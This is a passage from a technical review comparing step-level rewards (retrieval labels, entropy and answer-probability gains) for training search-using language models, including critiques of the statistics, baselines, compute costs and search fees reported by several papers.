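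On 1,200 separate questions built in the same way, the model trained with coverage found 32.0% of the required evidence, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on outcomes alone. It made only slightly more searches, 2.55 per question versus 2.45. When the two models had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally accurate, so the labels seem to have taught the model to find evidence but not to use it better.

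### InfoReasoner at six reward weights

Hu and colleagues tried six weights for the answer-likelihood reward when training InfoReasoner's three-billion-parameter model. They scored the results by exact match, averaged over seven question sets.

| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.304 | 0.320 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a weight of 0.6 gives the best balance between searching and answering. But the scores alternately rise and fall as the weight increases, with the largest change, 4.2 points, between 0.6 and 0.8. If the balance explained the results, the scores would probably rise up to the best weight and then fall. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so the pattern may mostly reflect chance differences in training.

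The five runs with the reward average 32.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the exact weight made no difference, the best of five such runs would typically score about 34%, close to the 34.6% at a weight of 0.6. The average gain of 2.3 points is therefore a fairer estimate of the reward's effect than the reported 4.7. Even this gain is uncertain, because the only run without the reward would have a one-in-six chance of scoring lowest of the six if the reward had no effect.

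The gain was clearest on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 53.8% without the reward to at least 59.0% at every nonzero weight tested. At a weight of 0.8, the model did slightly worse than without the reward on all four multi-hop sets, whose questions step rewards should help most. The researchers compared the weights on the same test sets as their main results, which tends to make the chosen weight look better than it is.

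Liang and colleagues provide stronger evidence for IG-Search. They trained their three-billion-parameter model and its baseline three times each. The model averaged 43.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the baseline averaged 40.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The gain is smaller than the one reported for InfoReasoner but much less likely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also compared IGPO with five algorithms that used only outcome rewards, training the same model with each. Those five scored between 47.3 and 52.0, while IGPO scored 60.2, so its lead is larger than the differences between them. With only the turn rewards, the model scored 53.5, slightly above the 51.9 for ordinary GRPO. This is evidence that training did not collapse in this experiment. Wang and colleagues say it shows that the reward is not subject to reward hacking, but a good average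 score does not rule out hacking.

### The same baseline in different papers

The InfoReasoner and IG-Search papers both use Search-R1 and AutoRefine as baselines, and both report the average share of exact matches on the same seven question sets. IG-Search builds on AutoRefine, which makes the model summarise the documents after each search.

| Baseline | InfoReasoner paper | IG-Search paper |
|---|---|---|
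| Search-R1, 3 billion, base | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| Search-R1, 3 billion, instruct | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| Search-R1, 7 billion, base | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| AutoRefine, 3 billion, base | 21.7% | 40.5% |
| AutoRefine, 7 billion, base | 36.9% | 45.5% |

These differences can change which method appears better. InfoReasoner's smaller model scored 34.6%, which is 12.9 points above the AutoRefine score in the InfoReasoner paper but 5.9 points below the AutoRefine score in the IG-Search paper.

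Part of the gap comes from the limit on searches, which was two for InfoReasoner and five for IG-Search. When Hu and colleagues raised the limit for Search-R1, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 30.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 32.4% to 34.6% on HotpotQA. The limit should hardly matter for questions about a single fact, such as those in Natural Questions, yet the smaller AutoRefine model scored 28.1% on that dataset in one paper and 46.7% in the other. Something else must differ, perhaps the prompt, the way the program extracts answers, or the quality of the retraining.

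The IG-Search paper also compares its probability-based reward with StepSearch's retrieval labels. It reports that IG-Search matches or exceeds StepSearch on all four multi-hop sets, with the base models averaging 35.5% and 29.4%, respectively. However, IG-Search also used different training questions, a different algorithm and a reward for good summaries. AutoRefine, which has neither StepSearch's labels nor IG-Search's new reward, averaged 32.5%, so more than half of IG-Search's advantage over StepSearch appears without the probability-based reward.

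A small test set can also strongly affect an average. IG-Search's instruct model leads GiGPO by an average of only 0.9 points across the seven sets because GiGPO scored 64.1% on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, the lead is 4.7 points.

### Computation, search fees and annotation

InfoReasoner's reward takes a lot of compute because the model has to write twelve new answers for each context, and grouping them by meaning takes 132 entailment checks. Computing the reward took 225.8 seconds of an average 472.2-second training step. Hu and colleagues estimate that this made training take 1.9 times as long, but they subtracted the reward's time from the total instead of timing a separate run. Over 300 steps, the reward added 18.8 hours on eight GPUs, or about 150 GPU-hours.

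IG-Search takes much less time because the model only scores a given answer, which needs a single pass over the text, whereas writing an answer needs a pass for every token. The reward added 15 seconds to a 236-second step, or 6.4%. Liang and colleagues averaged these times over only four steps near the start of training. If the added time stayed the same for all 200 steps, the reward would add about seven GPU-hours.

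IGPO adds even less time, under 0.02% of each step. It appends one copy of the known answer for each turn to the end of the finished run, and restricts each copy to depend only on the text up to that turn. One pass can then score all the turns. IG-Search cannot use this method in the same way because it has to replace the search results with random documents.

Search fees can exceed the cost of computing the reward. An IGPO training step includes 512 attempts, each with up to nine searches. At the $5 per thousand searches that Xie, Gopinath and colleagues cite, the searches in one step could cost up to $23. Zhao and colleagues used only stored documents because web searches would have cost too much for their roughly 100 training runs.

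To test whether a search was needed, SAAS and Search-G1 also have to generate extra answers without search.

Few papers report the cost of annotation. WebGPT's demonstrations took about 1,550 hours of human work. If we assume $20 an hour for labor and $2 per GPU-hour, the demonstrations would cost $31,000 and InfoReasoner's reward about $300 per training run. Developers can reuse the demonstrations, so the reward's total cost would match theirs after about 100 runs. The comparison is rough, because the demonstrations also taught the model how to browse and write answers.

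Automatic labels are probably much cheaper. Huang, Hou and colleagues built their questions with templates and a language model, but don't report what this cost. Training took 28–31 hours on two GPUs in the seven conditions they timed. Their approach needs a database of facts linked to source documents, which most companies don't have for their internal documents.

None of these rewards requires extra computation once the model is in use, but the number of searches still matters. Hu and colleagues say InfoReasoner matches Search-R1's best score on HotpotQA with 66.7% fewer retrieval calls. This figure compares limits of two and six searches, not the number of searches the models made. Search-R1 was already within 2.2 points of its best score with a limit of two.

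### The four signals side by side

| Signal | Labels needed | Extra computation | When it goes stale | Typical failure | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval labels | When to search or what to find | Little during training, but labelling comes first | When the model learns the fact or the evidence changes | The model looks up facts it already knows | Tasks that need citations, current facts or specified evidence |
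| Falling entropy | None | About twice the training time with InfoReasoner's sampling | Stays current if recomputed with the model being trained | The model becomes confident in a wrong answer | Questions without known answers, if the sources are reliable |
| Rising probability of the known answer | Known answers | From under 0.02% to about 90% more time | When the known answer goes out of date, or if a frozen model computes the reward | A good search loses reward because it supports another valid answer | Questions with one short, stable answer |
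| Final correctness with a test of need | Known answers | Extra attempts without search, or classifiers that need refitting | When the known answer goes out of date or developers stop repeating the test | A lucky guess counts as knowledge | Questions with checkable answers, where searches are costly |

The entry for falling entropy is the least certain, because there are no results for that reward alone.

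### Larger models and open-ended research

Most of these experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters. A larger model may give more informative probabilities, but it also answers more questions correctly without help, which leaves less room for improvement. IGPO's gain over ordinary GRPO was 16.6 points with three billion parameters and 8.3 with seven billion. IG-Search's gain shrank less. It was 3.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.5 with three billion, 2.1 with seven billion and 2.3 with fourteen billion. These results suggest that the benefit does not disappear quickly as models grow, but they are weak evidence about models many times larger.

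On WebDetective, a harder benchmark of long, multi-step searches, InfoReasoner's smaller model scored 30.0% and Search-R1 scored 26.5%. The scores fit a test of 200 questions, which would make the difference only seven questions. Hu and colleagues also list 29.5% for GPT-5-Chat, but they took that score from the benchmark's own paper, so the conditions may have differed.

*Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that search the live web with text and images. In distillation, a small model makes its own attempts and learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to each token. The teacher judges a query before seeing its results. In one example, the small model found the answer by searching in Japanese for information about free admission to an art museum, but ordinary distillation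 penalised the query because the teacher preferred a different one.

In one study, the teacher's preference and the change in the known answer's probability pointed in opposite directions for 43.7% of searches. Using the change in probability to adjust training raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.4 points for a two-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for a four-billion-parameter model. The approach therefore works beyond text questions and stored documents, but it still needs known answers.

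When Zhao and colleagues raised the search limit from 4 to 32 in both training and testing, Search-R1's score fell from 49.5% to 43.3% and IGPO's from 49.1% to 44.9%. They attribute this partly to unstable training, and note that current multi-hop questions rarely require more than eight searches. Testing which signal would be best for an investigation that takes a hundred searches would require harder questions.

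Open-ended research also lacks a single known answer. Liang and colleagues suggest replacing the known answer with the one that most of the model's attempts give. This would remove the need for answer labels, but when most attempts make the same mistake, the reward would favour searches that support it. For a research report, developers could instead use a list of facts that a good report should contain and measure how much each search raises the probability of each fact. That would be closer to the short questions in these experiments, but experts would have to write the lists, and the reward would still miss useful findings they had not expected.
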